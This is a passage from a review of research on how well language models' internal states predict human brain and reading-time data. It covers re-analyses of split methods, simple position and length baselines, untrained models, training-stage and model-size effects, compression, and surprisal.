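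The researchers compared every left-to-right transformer with every bidirectional one. The left-to-right model was significantly better in 51.1% of these comparisons when they used the last token, even with contiguous splits, but in fewer than 10% when they used the mean, the sum or the best method for each model. The last token was the most common choice but performed worst overall on Pereira2018.

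Schrimpf and colleagues had also reported that models that did well on one dataset tended to do well on the others. This held in all nine tests with shuffled splits, but in only one with contiguous splits and the static embeddings excluded. We would expect this if the shuffled scores largely measured how similar a model's hidden states are within a passage or story, since that similarity would help on any dataset.

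Hadidi and colleagues also retested the link between next-word prediction and encoding performance, using the original perplexity values. With contiguous splits, they found no significant correlation on any dataset among the 34 language models alone. The correlation was significant only when they included the two static embeddings, which are poor at both tasks. Two such outliers can produce a correlation even if the other points show no trend.

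A test with 34 models can miss a weak trend, because a correlation must reach about 0.29 to be significant. If the true correlation on a dataset were 0.44, the average reported in 2021, the test would detect it slightly more than 80% of the time. Any real correlation on these datasets is therefore probably weaker than the original one, but it need not be zero.

### Position, sentence length and word meaning

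Contiguous splits rule out OASM as an explanation, but other simple features carry over between passages. The researchers built a second baseline from position and word rate. For Pereira2018 it has five features. Four, slightly blurred, mark whether a sentence comes first, second, third or fourth in its passage, and the fifth is the number of words. The first sentence of every passage has the same position features, so a regression can apply what it learns to new passages.

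For Fedorenko2016, where people read one word at a time, the baseline has nine features. One rises steadily from the first word to the eighth, and the other eight each mark one word position. For Blank2014, the baseline has a word count for each scan and a set of signals that rise at the start of a story and then level off, the slowest after about 100 seconds.

This baseline did about as well as static embeddings on Pereira2018. It did about as well as language models on Fedorenko2016 and better than them on Blank2014. For Pereira2018, the researchers added GloVe vectors to the baseline because the combination predicted responses better than either set alone. GloVe did not improve predictions on the other two datasets, so they left it out there.

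| Dataset | Simple features | Share of GPT-2 XL's explained variance | Places where GPT-2 XL adds significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | Position, word rate, GloVe | over 85% | 3.4% of voxels |
| Fedorenko2016 | Position | over 80% | 4.7% of electrodes |
| Blank2014 | Position, word rate | nearly 100% | none |

Replacing GPT-2 XL with RoBERTa, Llama or RWKV gave similar results. The figure for Blank2014 means little because GPT-2 XL explains almost nothing in that dataset. The last column may understate GPT-2 XL's contribution, since a small gain in a noisy voxel can easily fail to reach significance. On Pereira2018, GPT-2 XL had a significantly higher average correlation than the simple features for two of the three ways of combining tokens.

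The preprint reports values for the two Pereira2018 experiments as shares of the variance in the recordings. Its main analysis used static vectors from another source, but GloVe gave similar results.

| Features | 384 sentences | 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Position and length | 0.013 | 0.031 |
| With static word vectors | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| With word senses and syntax as well | 0.027 | 0.043 |
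| GPT-2 XL alone | 0.032 | 0.037 |
| All of these together | 0.032 | 0.045 |

In the smaller experiment, position and length alone explain 85% as much variance as GPT-2 XL, and with static word vectors they explain more than it does. In the larger experiment, position and length explain only 43% as much, and GPT-2 XL explains more than all the simpler features combined. Feghhi and colleagues also added word senses and syntax, which both brought only small gains. The word-sense vectors distinguish, for example, the animal and the computer device called a mouse. To represent syntax, the researchers averaged GPT-2 XL's hidden states over 100 sentences with the same grammatical structure as the original but different content words.

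### How an untrained GPT-2 carries position and length

Schrimpf and colleagues had taken the high scores of untrained transformers as a sign that the architecture itself is somewhat brain-like. In the re-analysis, position and word rate accounted for over 98% of the variance that untrained GPT-2 XL explains in each of the three datasets. Adding the untrained model did not significantly improve the predictions for any voxel, electrode or region.

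An untrained network still receives a vector for each token's position. These vectors are random, but the 40th position, for example, has the same vector in every passage. Second sentences take up roughly the same positions in every passage, so when the experimenter adds up the hidden states of their tokens, the sums resemble each other. A regression can use this resemblance to distinguish second sentences from third ones.

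Sentence length gets in through a function called GELU, which each layer applies to intermediate values. It multiplies a value $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Large positive values pass through almost unchanged, while negative values shrink towards zero. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, they average zero, but the outputs average

$$E[\text{GELU}(z)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi}} \approx 0.28 .$$

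Because of this positive average, every token's hidden state $h_t$ contains the same constant part $c$ in addition to a part $e_t$ that differs from token to token. The sum over a sentence of $n$ tokens is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t = n\,c + \sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t .$$

The constant part grows in proportion to $n$, while the varying parts partly cancel. A linear regression can therefore estimate the sentence's length from the sum.

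Feghhi and colleagues also report which layer of the untrained model did best for each of ten different sets of random weights. In the larger Pereira2018 experiment, it was the input layer for six of the ten. This layer comes before the model applies any attention, so the transformer architecture can hardly explain its score.

Martin Schrimpf and Greta Tuckute, who also co-wrote the 2021 study, have since returned to untrained models in *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites the preprint and adopts a stricter split for Pereira2018 that keeps all passages on a topic in the same set. This halved the raw scores of trained models and reduced those of untrained models even more. The paper also concludes that current models leave room for improvement on these tests, whereas the 2021 study had put GPT-2 XL close to 100% on two of them.

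AlKhamissi and colleagues still see a role for architecture, because untrained models scored about half as high as trained ones. They tested the components of a single untrained transformer layer and found that attention combined with position vectors gave the best fit. Networks that combined information from several tokens, even by simple averaging, did better than networks that used only the last token. They attribute this to the integration of context over time.

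AlKhamissi and colleagues' results don't rule out the simpler explanation, because combining tokens and adding position vectors are also the two steps that bring sentence length and position into the hidden states. Untrained models did better with fixed position vectors added to the tokens than with rotary encoding, which represents position inside the attention step. They suggest that the fixed vectors may let a model track word positions. Adding position and word rate as a baseline on all their datasets would show whether the architecture explains anything more.

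### Word meaning and word order

Other members of the 2021 study's team had noticed a problem with shuffled splits before the preprint appeared. In *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of a sentence GPT-2 XL needs to predict the brain's response to it. They fitted the regression on the original Pereira2018 sentences, then gave GPT-2 XL altered versions of the test sentences and predicted people's responses to the originals.

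| Text given to GPT-2 XL | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.35 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 0.32 |
| Word order reversed | 0.27 |
| Content words only | 0.28 |
| Nouns only | 0.21 |
| Function words only | 0.06 |
| Paraphrase | 0.31 |
| Another sentence from the same passage | 0.31 |
| Another sentence on the same topic | 0.11 |
| Random words | 0.03 |

Reversing the word order lowered the score by about a quarter, while removing the content words lowered it by more than four fifths. Kauf and colleagues concluded that the fit depends mainly on word meanings and much less on syntax.

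These scores come from shuffled splits. It looks suspicious that a different sentence from the same passage worked as well as a paraphrase, which is much closer to the original in meaning and wording. OASM would produce a similar pattern, because it treats all sentences in a passage as nearly interchangeable. The comparison is not quite fair, though, since in about 54% of cases the test set contained no other sentence from the passage and the original stayed in place. With only two splits, this fell to 17%, and the overall pattern remained.

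When the researchers used random words for both training and testing, and also gave GPT-2 XL the preceding "sentences" of the passage, the scores were surprisingly high, even though the words had no connection to what people had read. The "sentences" in a passage shared context, so the model's hidden states for them were similar. The effect disappeared when the researchers kept each passage entirely within either the training set or the test set.

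The same change lowered the score for the original sentences from about 0.35 to about 0.10. Kauf and colleagues considered three causes: shared context in the model, autocorrelation in the recordings, and the difficulty of predicting responses to new topics. They doubted that shared context was the main cause, because sentences without context still reached 0.26 with shuffled splits. They could not separate the effects of the other two. Hadidi and colleagues addressed the problem of new topics by holding out only some of the passages in each broad category, so the training data still contained related ones.

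According to the re-analysis, Pereira2018 is poorly suited to separating the contributions of meaning and syntax. Position and word rate alone account for about 55% of the variance that GloVe explains and over 80% of what the syntax features explain. The preprint gives some support to the conclusion about word meaning, since adding static vectors clearly improved on position and length. But the small contribution from syntax on these sentences doesn't show that syntax matters little to the brain, because readers can usually guess who did what from the words in a sentence, with little help from their order. Kauf and colleagues expected stronger effects for sentences like "The boy introduced the teacher to the girl", where only the order shows who met whom.

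*When word order matters* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2025) used highly controlled sentences and found that brain responses, like models that explicitly include sentence structure, reflected sentence meaning beyond the meanings of the words. Large language models behaved differently. The weak effect of syntax in Pereira2018 may therefore come partly from the stimuli and partly from the language models.

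### Taking position out of the models

In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2025) removed position information from trained models by setting their position vectors to zero, rather than adding it to a baseline. The study used the smaller Pereira2018 experiment and included all four sizes of GPT-2. Brain scores fell by up to 0.4, and models that read from left to right lost more than bidirectional ones.

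This confirms that the scores depend on position, but there are two possible reasons. The model may need position to represent the structure of a sentence, which would be a linguistic reason, or the regression may use position directly, as it does in the simple baseline. Zeroing the position vectors also gives a trained model input unlike anything in its training data, which can damage its hidden states in many ways. Fitting position and sentence length alongside the hidden states, with and without the position vectors, would help separate these possibilities.

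Parra also tested whether the results come from having too many dimensions by reducing each person's fMRI data to 50 components. The intact models' scores stayed about the same. But GPT-2 XL still supplied 1,600 features for about 194 training sentences, so the test doesn't address overfitting from wide hidden states.

As a further control, the study tested three models trained on protein sequences. They scored at most 0.03, while the weakest text model scored 0.23. This shows that a network trained on the wrong kind of data can fail completely. But models built for protein sequences are poorly suited to English text, so they are a weak test of how much training on language matters.

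Parra describes five 80/20 splits but no step to keep passages together, so neighbouring sentences may have ended up in both the training and test sets. Parra also represented sentences differently in the two types of model, using the mean of all tokens for left-to-right models and a single special token for bidirectional ones. The conclusion that left-to-right models fit the brain better is therefore open to the same objection as the 2021 ranking.

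### How far the criticism reaches

Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the three datasets. They identified eight studies that used shuffled splits, which only Kauf and colleagues had clearly reported. Seven of the eight used at least one of these datasets. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one used shuffled splits. Antonello and colleagues, for example, avoided shuffling by testing on whole stories kept out of the training data.

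Samuel Nastase, who worked on several of the podcast studies, reviewed a 2025 version of the paper in his *Open reviews* (2025). He agreed that the error was real and undermined core results from 2021, but he worried that readers would "throw the baby out with the bathwater". That version had "Illusions of alignment" in its title and stated that they "emerge from fragile methods". The published title more carefully describes spurious alignment that "can emerge from non-robust methods".

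Nastase pointed out that other studies have found the correlation between next-word prediction and encoding performance in better data. One, by Caucheteux and King, recorded about 100 people with fMRI and 95 with MEG. The published re-analysis accepts this point and describes the evidence from other datasets as mixed but leaning positive. The failed replication therefore removes the original evidence for the correlation but does not show that the correlation is absent in general.

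He also questioned the choice of voxels. A voxel could pass the test for the language network by responding strongly to every sentence, but an encoding model can only predict differences between sentences. Responses outside the network may vary more with meaning, and simple features might predict them less well. The published article lists this among its limitations.

Overfitting may also have made GPT-2 XL look worse than it is. The position baseline for Pereira2018 has five features and GPT-2 XL has 1,600, and the smaller experiment leaves only about 200 sentences for training. Datasets with many hours of recordings per person might show a larger gap between GPT-2 XL and the simple features. Fodor (2025), in *How well do language models describe the brain?*, re-analysed six fMRI datasets and found that transformers usually did modestly better than static embeddings, and that the difference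 was unrelated to model size.

The hardest problem is that a regression may attribute brain activity to position when the activity reflects real language processing. In Fedorenko2016, activity at many electrodes rises from the first word of a sentence to the last, and the researchers who collected the data interpreted the rise as the brain building up the meaning of the sentence. Many of the sentences also have a similar structure, so a word's position gives some information about its grammatical role. In the larger Pereira2018 experiment, the passages tend to present information in a similar order. Simpler features can match over 80% of GPT-2 XL's success, but some of that share may still reflect how people understand sentences.

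Reanalyzing the same recordings can't settle this, because the sentences in each passage always came in the same order. Kauf and colleagues suggested collecting responses to a similarly varied set of sentences in random order, so that sentences on related topics don't follow one another.

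## 2023 to 2026: does a more capable model resemble the brain more?

Hadidi and colleagues found no reliable correlation between next-word prediction and encoding performance on the three datasets from 2021. But a language model can be capable in other ways, such as knowing a language's grammar or reasoning well about what a text describes. These abilities develop at different speeds during training, so researchers can check which one improves along with encoding performance.

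*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald et al., 2023) distinguishes formal competence, the knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to understand language and use it in the world. Functional competence also takes reasoning and general knowledge. The distinction comes from neuroscience. The language network responds strongly to sentences but not to arithmetic or music, and people with brain damage confined to the language areas can lose their language and still do mathematics. If this division is right, a model's fit to the language network should depend mostly on its formal competence.

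A language model need not have the same division between formal and functional mechanisms. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) raises the possibility that models would be better at functional tasks if they had it.

Tests of formal competence typically use pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". The score is how often the model gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Many tests of functional competence similarly compare the probabilities the model gives to several possible answers to a question about science or everyday life. These scores, like perplexity, come from the model's word predictions, but perplexity averages over every word of a text, and most of those words have little to do with any particular rule or fact.

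### Training on as much text as a child hears

Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, trained four models with the GPT-2 small architecture on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, respectively, from books and Wikipedia. By one estimate, children hear 3 to 11 million words a year, so 100 million words is roughly what a ten-year-old has heard.

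Hosseini and colleagues compared each model's encoding performance on Pereira2018 with that of the fully trained GPT-2. The models trained on 1 million and 10 million words did significantly worse ($p = 0.007$ and $0.016$), but those trained on 100 million and 1 billion words did not ($p = 0.99$ and $0.82$). They concluded that a realistic amount of language is enough for near-maximal performance, which answers a common objection to using language models as models of people.

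The two high $p$-values are weaker evidence than they look. The correction for multiple comparisons multiplied each value by five, the number of comparisons, so the uncorrected values are about 0.20 and 0.16. The test also treated the two models' scores as if they came from separate groups of people, although the participants were the same. A paired test would have been better at detecting a small difference.

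In these experiments, a child's amount of text was enough only with a lot of repetition. The model with 100 million words went through its text more than a dozen times, processing about 1.9 billion tokens. In another experiment, Hosseini and colleagues followed a GPT-2 model during training on a collection of 9 billion tokens, where nearly all the text it processed early on was new. After 105 million tokens, this model still did significantly worse than the fully trained one, but after about 1 billion the difference was no longer significant.

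In both experiments, encoding performance rose as perplexity fell, but only up to a point. Between 10 billion and 105 billion training tokens, the model kept getting better at predicting words, but its encoding performance fell slightly.

Hosseini and colleagues followed the 2021 procedure, including shuffled splits and ordinary least squares. A model can score well on shuffled splits by learning which sentences belong together, and it may not need much text to learn that. The early plateau therefore needed to be tested with stricter splits.

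Their untrained models also raise doubts about how to measure the benefit of training. An untrained GPT-2 with the usual random starting weights predicted brain responses well above chance. Another, with every weight drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution around zero, scored about zero. The two had the same architecture, so an untrained model's score is incomplete without a description of how its weights were set.

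### Following eight models through training

AlKhamissi and colleagues ran a test with stricter splits between training and test data. They followed eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, through about 300 billion tokens of training, using 34 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for each model. The brain data were Pereira2018, Blank2014, Fedorenko2016, Tuckute and colleagues' average responses to 1,000 sentences, and Narratives, a collection of fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. They held out whole topics or stories for testing where they could, and long segments where a dataset had only two stories.

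They measured formal competence with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and SyntaxGym, which has 31 tests of grammar. They measured functional competence with six tests of science knowledge and of social, physical and common-sense reasoning. The three smallest models could not beat chance on many of these tests, so the comparison covers only the other five models.

The brain score stayed near its untrained level for the first 128 million tokens, then rose steeply and peaked at around 8 billion. It was flat or fell slightly for the remaining 97% of training. Formal competence levelled off at around 4 billion tokens, while functional competence kept improving to the end. The curves were similar in small and large models. As a control, the researchers also predicted activity in the primary visual cortex in the Pereira2018 dataset. Training did not change the fit there, so the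 improvement was not common to all brain areas.

To compare the curves, they used each kind of competence separately to predict the brain score across checkpoints. They fitted the regression on nine tenths of the checkpoints, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times. Formal competence gave a significantly higher $R^2$ than functional competence (Wilcoxon test, $W = 0$, $p \approx 0.002$). A $W$ of zero means that formal competence had the higher $R^2$ in all ten repetitions, and 0.002 is the lowest $p$-value this test can give with ten pairs.

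The result is weaker evidence than its $p$-value would normally indicate, because neighbouring checkpoints of one model are very similar. The ten repetitions mostly confirm a single observation, that the brain score and formal competence level off early while functional competence doesn't. Anything else a model learns in the first few billion tokens would have passed the same test.

Word meaning is an obvious candidate. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* reports that removing the content words from a sentence worsened GPT-2 XL's predictions far more than reversing the word order. Parra's small models fitted Pereira2018 about as well after training on stories with shuffled words, which offer little grammar to learn. BLiMP and SyntaxGym mainly test grammar, so they don't show when a model learns what words mean.

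The brain score also began to rise before formal competence did, which counts somewhat against the idea that formal competence produces the fit. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the grammar tests miss gradual early progress, because a model gets no credit for an answer until it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability than the wrong one. This is plausible, and they could check it by measuring the difference in probability instead of counting correct answers.

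They repeated the study with SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model from another family. Its earliest checkpoint comes after 250 billion tokens of training, long after the expected plateau. The table gives the averages over the five brain datasets and over the tests of each competence.

| Training tokens | Brain score | Formal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 billion | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| 1 trillion | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
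| 2 trillion | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 3 trillion | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 4 trillion | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

AlKhamissi and colleagues read these results as a stable brain score alongside growing functional competence. But across all 16 checkpoints, the small changes in the published average brain score correlate with functional competence at about 0.7, compared with about 0.1 for formal competence. This is only weak evidence, because the brain score varies little and some of the functional scores look faulty. For example, three of the six tests are at chance level at 3 trillion tokens and recover by the next checkpoint. Still, the SmolLM2 results do not add much support for a special role of formal competence.

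In the SmolLM2 results, Pereira2018 and Fedorenko2016 together contribute about 70% of the average, and Narratives contributes almost nothing. In the re-analysis by Hadidi and colleagues, position, sentence length and static word vectors could account for most of what GPT-2 XL explained on Pereira2018 and Fedorenko2016. The early plateau may therefore partly reflect how soon a model represents these simple properties.

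AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that the brain score correlated strongly with next-word prediction during the first 2 billion tokens, but only weakly after that. This agrees with Hosseini and colleagues, and it may explain why the 2021 correlation across finished models was so fragile. Nearly all published models were trained on far more than 8 billion tokens. Among such models, better next-word prediction would go with little or no improvement in fit, unless size or some other difference also mattered.

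### Size with a fixed number of features

In the same study, model size made little difference. AlKhamissi and colleagues took 128 units, or single numbers, from each model's hidden states, choosing those that responded most differently to sentences and to strings of nonwords. At the end of training, the average brain score was lower for the 6.9-billion-parameter model than for the 1-billion-parameter model. With 1,024 or 4,096 units, the scores rose slightly and the order of the models stayed mostly the same.

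Selecting a fixed number of units removes the advantage larger models get from having more regression features, but it may put them at a disadvantage. The selected units are a much smaller share of a large network, which may spread the same information over more units. The selection also favours units that distinguish sentences from nonwords, while an encoding model has to predict how neural responses differ between sentences.

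Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, kept the full hidden states and got a different result. They used fMRI recordings of nine people listening to stories from The Moth Radio Hour, with 3,737 scans for fitting and 291 for testing. They tested models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters from three recent families, LLaMA 3.2, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1. In each family, the 3-billion-parameter model predicted the recordings about as well as the larger ones, while those with 1 or 1.5 billion did worse. The table compares the Qwen2.5 models, using each model's best layer.

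| Comparison | Difference in brain score | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion over 1.5 billion | 0.073 | 0.004 |
| 7 billion over 1.5 billion | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 14 billion over 1.5 billion | 0.073 | 0.025 |
| 3 billion over 7 billion | 0.028 | 0.06 |
| 14 billion over 7 billion | 0.028 | 0.10 |
| 3 billion over 14 billion | 0.000 | 1.00 |

GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters, which is in the range that Oota and colleagues consider too small. But they did not test it, and parameter counts are hard to compare across model families. Qwen2.5 was trained on far more text than GPT-2, and the smallest OPT model in the study by Antonello and colleagues, with 125 million parameters, was only about 15% behind the best one.

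The brain score drops surprisingly far between the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 1.5-billion-parameter one, falling by 0.073 from 0.924, or about 8%. On the slope that Antonello and colleagues measured, halving a model's size should reduce the fit by a little over 1%. Either something other than size makes the 1.5-billion-parameter model fit worse, or the relation between size and fit is much less smooth than earlier studies found.

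The plateau above 3 billion parameters is easier to reconcile with earlier work. That slope predicts a gain of about 0.027 from 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. The difference between the 14-billion and 7-billion models has a standard error of about 0.014. If the error is similar for the difference between 3 billion and 14 billion, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.03 in each direction, so a gain of the expected size could have gone undetected.

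Two choices in the method also limit the advantage a large model can show. Oota and colleagues gave every model at most 20 preceding words, so a model that uses long context well could not benefit from it. Even the small models had more features, counting the four delayed copies, than there were scans for fitting.

The effect of size was strongest in the angular gyrus, the posterior cingulate cortex and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which combine information over longer stretches of a story, and weaker in the lateral temporal areas. Functional competence may matter more in such regions than in the language network. AlKhamissi and colleagues expect it to matter in networks for reasoning, but they could not test this because the sentences in existing datasets don't engage those networks reliably. In *Hierarchical Predictive Alignment in the Human Language Network*, Duan, Wang and Cai (2026)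 propose that different regions come to fit a model at different stages of its training, and they studied 31 checkpoints of a Pythia model to test this.

### Compressed models

Oota and colleagues also compressed finished models, which can change their abilities without changing the number of layers or features. They used three quantization methods (AWQ, SmoothQuant and GPTQ), which store each weight with fewer bits, and pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. These are the brain scores of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

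| Version | Brain score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.924 ± 0.033 |
| AWQ | 0.933 ± 0.035 |
| SmoothQuant | 0.930 ± 0.035 |
| GPTQ | 0.910 ± 0.037 |
| 10% of weights removed | 0.910 ± 0.032 |
| 25% of weights removed | 0.908 ± 0.033 |
| 50% of weights removed | 0.907 ± 0.043 |

The model lost less than 2% of its score when half of its weights were pruned, but the same pruning caused a marked drop in the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Oota and colleagues identify GPTQ as the only harmful quantization method, though in this table its effect is no larger than the effect of removing a tenth of the weights, a level of pruning they describe as preserving the fit.

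To measure language skills, Oota and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the hidden states for about 200 datasets covering morphology, syntax, semantics, discourse and reasoning. Compression harmed morphology, syntax and discourse most, but it left brain fit mostly intact. They conclude that a model can lose language skills without a similar loss of brain fit.

Their detailed results only partly support this. AWQ and SmoothQuant largely preserved both the skills and the fit, while GPTQ tended to reduce both, so the two seem weakly linked rather than independent. The better evidence comes from the models with about 1 billion parameters, which did about as well as larger ones on the language tests but clearly worse on the brain data. If the skills in these tests were enough for a good fit, those models should have matched the larger ones on the brain data too.

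### Why larger models' surprisal fits reading times worse

Within the GPT-2 family, surprisal from the smallest model predicts reading times best. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) tested whether this pattern holds across 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with up to 66 billion parameters, and looked for its cause. The reading times came from 181 people who read ten stories by revealing one word at a time, and from ten people whose eye movements were tracked as they read newspaper editorials.

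In all three families, larger models fit both datasets worse. The trend was significant in all six cases except GPT-2 on the stories ($p = 0.07$), where a line fitted to only four models had little chance of reaching significance.

Oh and Schuler then looked for the words that caused the trend and found that larger models gave too little surprisal to nouns and adjectives, above all to names. Someone who has read "Elvis" may still slow down at "Presley", because the name brings up memories and associations, but a large model gives "Presley" a probability close to 1. On the affected nouns and adjectives, surprisal typically fell by more than 2 bits from the smallest model to the largest. Each bit less surprisal doubles the probability, so the largest model gave these words over four times the probability that the smallest did.

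Words like "could" and "should" caused errors in the other direction. All the models assigned them about the same surprisal. But a larger model's surprisal values are lower overall, so the regression multiplies them by a larger number to match people's reading times. As a result, it predicts reading times that are too long for these words.

Oh and Schuler followed this up in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), with models that varied in both size and amount of training. For most models of a modern size, surprisal fit reading times best after about 2 billion training tokens, and the fit then declined. This helps explain why earlier studies of small, briefly trained networks found that better models fitted reading times better, since those networks had not yet reached the point where the fit declines. The result also agrees with AlKhamissi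 and colleagues, who correlated reading times with Pythia's surprisal. This correlation and the brain score rose together early in training, but later, in the larger models, they tended to move in opposite directions.

So a model's surprisal can become less humanlike while its hidden states still fit the brain well. To see how, let $h$ be the last hidden state before a word $w$, and let the model store an output vector $u_v$ for every word $v$ in its vocabulary. Ignoring words that consist of several tokens, the surprisal of $w$ is

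$$s(w) = -u_w^\top h + \log \sum_v e^{u_v^\top h} .$$

Calculating surprisal reduces the whole hidden state to one number, and a study of surprisal can only multiply that number by a constant. An encoding study instead fits its own weights to the hidden state. It usually uses the hidden state after the model has read the word, which contains information about the word itself.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference.

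| Word | Extra reading time | Surprisal, small model | Surprisal, large model | Is it a name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 ms | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| walked | 20 ms | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| young | 30 ms | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Presley | 40 ms | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The small model's surprisal has a correlation of 0.99 with reading time, and the large model's only 0.21, because the large model's surprisal is so low for "Presley". But if the large model's hidden states also encode that "Presley" is a name, a regression can give names a separate weight and fit all four reading times almost perfectly.

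Hosseini and colleagues could predict reading times well above chance from the hidden states of even untrained GPT-2 models, including the one that could not predict brain responses at all. They therefore moved their reading-time results to a supplement.

### Training a model to fit the brain badly

All the evidence so far in this debate comes from changing a model's size, training or precision and then measuring its fit to the brain. Merlin and Toneva did the reverse by changing the fit and measuring language skills. They placed a linear stage on top of the model's last layer and trained it to predict fMRI responses. Before the training signal passed from this stage into the language model, they reversed its sign. The language model therefore learned to alter its hidden states in whatever way made the predictions worse. It also continued to practise predicting text, and the total loss was

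$$\mathcal{L} = 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{brain}} ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss for predicting words and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{brain}}$ is the negative squared correlation between predicted and measured responses, averaged over voxels.

For the control models, they used the same procedure but shuffled the scans, so there was no real link between the text and the brain data to remove. They compared a pair of models only if both predicted text about equally well and the altered one fitted the brain data significantly worse. For BERT and the *Harry Potter* recordings, this left six of the eight participants.

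Merlin and Toneva conclude that a model needs to fit the brain to keep its language skills, because the altered models did worse on the language tests, most clearly in syntax and semantics. They measured how often one model beat the other by a significant margin, so their results don't show how much ability the altered models lost. GPT-2 gave the weakest results of the three models.

This experiment gives stronger evidence about cause than a correlation between two curves. It also separates next-word prediction from the fit to the brain, since the fit fell while the ability to predict held-out parts of the story stayed about the same. But the training removed whatever information in the hidden states helped to predict the scans, rather than a resemblance to the brain as such, and that information has other uses. For example, brain responses vary with sentence length and word meaning, and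 the language tests include tasks on sentence length and on which words a sentence contains. A model that has lost such information will do worse on those tasks, whether or not it ever processed language as a brain does.

Merlin and Toneva also trained models to fit the brain better, and these did better than the control models on the language tests in every setting. That comparison is harder to interpret because, of the two, only the control models had been trained with a reversed signal. With GPT-2 on *Harry Potter*, the fit to the brain improved significantly for only two participants, yet the advantage on the language tests was significant at $p < 0.001$. Much of that advantage may therefore come from the reversed signal making the control models worse. The improved models did better than the original models, which had none of this training, in most but not all settings.

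The random order of the scans is also the weak point of the main experiment. It leaves the control model with nothing consistent to remove, so that model may lose less information of any kind. A stricter control would replace the scans with another signal that the hidden states predict equally well, such as the rhythm of the text or the frequency of its words. If removing that signal harmed language skills just as much, the damage would not depend on the brain data.
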